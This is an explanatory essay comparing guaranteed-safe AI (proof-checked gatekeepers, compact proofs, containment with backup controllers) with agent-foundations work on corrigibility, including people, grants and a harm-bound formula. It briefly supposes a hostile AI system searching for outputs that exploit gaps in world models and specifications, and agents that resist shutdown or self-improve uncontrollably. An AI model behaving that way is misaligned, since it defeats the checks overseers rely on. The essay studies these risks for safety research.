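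Filan (2025), in *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, asked Gross how far the approach could go. Gross was then working on proofs from *crosscoders*, which compress the activity of all of a network's layers into a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof starts from the performance the network would have if the list were perfect, then allows for the list's errors. Gross had already learned from this work that a list can reproduce a network's activity exactly and still leave out how the features interact.

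He did not expect useful proofs about the large models companies deploy today. Even in the toy task, brute force on 20 numbers instead of four would take about as much computation as training GPT-4. He saw no fundamental obstacle if developers were willing to change a model to make it easier to understand, and he was advising projects that retrain small networks to suppress the noise.

Filan doubted that such proofs would help with the dangers he cared about, because a guarantee of good average performance doesn't rule out a rare disaster, and an output can look good without being good. Gross suggested proving something weak over a very wide range of inputs, for example that a second AI system would judge every output safe. If the proof were short enough, people could read it to learn why the outputs look safe, and might find that the reason was a bad one. Filan said a compact proof would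 then be so powerful that he was becoming more pessimistic about getting one, and Gross thought his pessimism was warranted.

Gross told Filan that people working on guaranteed-safe AI would do much better to prove things about what an AI system produces than about the system itself. In most high-stakes settings, he would have a general AI system write a smaller, more predictable program and prove that the program is safe. His preference separates the two programmes, because a gatekeeper can do without compact proofs, but a researcher who wants to know what a network is doing may value them even if they never certify anything.

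### Altair's theorems and Ammann's containment

Ammann describes guaranteed-safe AI as safety engineering and says it is not meant to solve agent foundations. Altair, who works in agent foundations, describes that field's aim in an August 2025 essay. He believes there are natural concepts of a *corrigible* agent (one that lets people correct it) and of a powerful optimiser that doesn't improve itself out of control. He hopes to find or invent the mathematics that captures these concepts and prove theorems about them, to help people build such systems.

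Altair spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and finds it hard to imagine an experiment that would help. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and building one to study could be fatal. He thinks people already have enough experience of agents and only need to make sense of it. He models his approach on the theory of computation, much of which people could have worked out in Charles Babbage's day without knowing about transistors.

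Readers challenged the comparison. Altair had written that Alan Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Two commenters thought Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics and that the practical work came later, and Altair admitted he wasn't very confident. An anonymous critic from outside AI safety pointed out that computation may be unusually easy to capture in mathematics, and asked why a theory of agents shouldn't apply to people or present-day AI models, both of which researchers can study.

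Altair replied that he does worry constantly about whether his assumptions match reality. After more than three years, he still had no theory whose claims were strong enough to test, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. He also said he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in the essay that existing AI models don't display what he is trying to understand, unless he means that the theory has to come first and will then apply more widely than the cases that prompted it.

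Another commenter, Cole Wyeth, offered a prediction of this kind. He had expected language models to predict data from the *universal distribution* (an idealised mixture of all computable patterns that favours simple ones) reasonably well without extra training, and he reported that they apparently do. Wyeth called the connection to agent foundations very loose, but the result suggests that abstract theory can lead to experiments on real systems.

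Altair and Ammann would count different results as success. Altair might want a theorem that any agent with a certain structure will let its operators switch it off, together with a way to recognise that structure in a grid controller. Ammann would be satisfied if the backup could always take over, whatever the controller's goals. Her scheme could work for decades without bringing Altair's theorem any closer, and the theorem couldn't be used to check whether a particular command will overload a power line.

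Guaranteed-safe AI and agent foundations share a wider purpose, but that doesn't make one a continuation of the other. Altair says his goal is entirely to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI, and Ammann wants to help humanity get safely through the arrival of very capable systems. MIRI's campaign for a halt has that purpose too, and nobody would call it a continuation of agent foundations for that reason.

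LessWrong lists Altair's essay first under its "Guaranteed Safe AI" tag, but the essay never mentions guaranteed-safe AI, so the tag is not evidence that Altair endorses the approach. The interview with Gross has the same tag, which fits better there because he and Filan discuss the approach directly.

### Two places for error

A supporter could argue that guaranteed-safe AI makes progress on the same problem by narrowing it. A disaster in an ordinary AI system might come from the training data, the training method or a goal that nobody noticed. With a gatekeeper, once people trust the proof checker, the risk the proof doesn't cover comes from a world model that leaves something out or a specification that permits something harmful. Ammann makes part of this argument when she writes that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that hers at least states them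 openly.

The earlier bound on harm was p + u, the proved ceiling plus the chance that the world does something the model rules out. If v is the chance that the checker accepts a bad proof, and s the chance of a harm that the specification doesn't count, the bound becomes

P(harm) ≤ p + u + v + s

If p is again one in ten thousand, v is one in a million, and u and s are each one in a hundred, the total is about 2%, nearly all of it from the model and the specification. The AI system's goals aren't a separate term, but they still matter because a hostile system would look for outputs that make u and s larger.

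The argument is useful because people can use it to decide where to look for errors. After an accident on a grid, investigators could compare the records with the model and then read the specification, as they might after a plane crash. They could also correct any errors they found for every controller that relied on the same model.

But most of the difficulty is in the world model and the specification. Dickson, writing from outside agent foundations, said that "many of the greatest challenges arise earlier in the process, around modelling and specification". Some of these challenges are questions that agent foundations set out to answer. For example, a world model has to account for the people who use it and the computer that runs it. A specification that defines harm as crossing a person's boundary needs a definition of that boundary.

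Omohundro's long-term hopes face the same problem. He imagines infrastructure that puts absolute limits on total computing power, uncontrolled self-improvement and "AI agency". A limit on computing power is fairly easy to write down because engineers can count arithmetic operations. But to limit agency they would need a formal test for it, and Altair is still looking for the concepts such a test would use. One commenter asked Omohundro whether he expected to formalise social systems from philosophers' current understanding of values and agency. The commenter did not expect this to be possible, and thought philosophy was moving too slowly to solve these problems in time.

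Engineers working on a grid battery can mostly avoid questions such as what an agent is, because the battery's safe range doesn't depend on the answers. The argument from two components works well there. For an AI system that advises governments, the argument mainly shows that whoever writes the model and the specification must now answer those questions. Agent foundations could therefore contribute to guaranteed-safe AI by supplying definitions, but guaranteed-safe AI does not itself answer the questions.

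### The people who worked in both

Kosoy's grant is the clearest personal link between the two fields. ARIA funded her project, *Learning-Theoretic AI Safety*, on which she was to work with David Manheim, Alexander Appel and Gergely Szucs. They planned to study infra-Bayesian regret bounds and learning from hypotheses that describe only part of the world, both part of her existing agenda. The grant shows that ARIA thought the theory might be useful and that Kosoy was willing to develop it with the programme's money, but not that she expected the gatekeeper to work.

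Skalse, a former co-author of Garrabrant's, has published in both fields. Gross came from software verification, where he had helped verify encryption code for secure websites and develop the proof assistant Coq. His paper cites the position paper in its first sentence and acknowledges initial support from Paul Christiano and funding from the Alignment Research Center. Christiano's earlier work on probability and self-reference links the project to the study of reflection.

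The others describe their work in different terms. ARIA introduces Dalrymple as a software engineer, though he built his original plan around infra-Bayesianism. Omohundro says he focuses on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI, and that his approach doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system that produces a solution. Ammann calls her approach safety engineering, not agent foundations. None of these descriptions presents the work as a continuation of agent foundations, though all three people found some of the same mathematics useful.

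Of the 22 theory projects, Kosoy's is the only one led by any of the seven researchers who did most to compare the two programmes. By August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of the projects as active, including those led by Staton and Rosas, and seven as closed, including Kosoy's. The remaining continuity between the programmes is therefore in their method, the mathematics of uncertainty. Only Skalse and the four people on Kosoy's grant seem to have carried it from agent foundations to guaranteed-safe AI, and Dalrymple was the first to see a use for Kosoy's theory.
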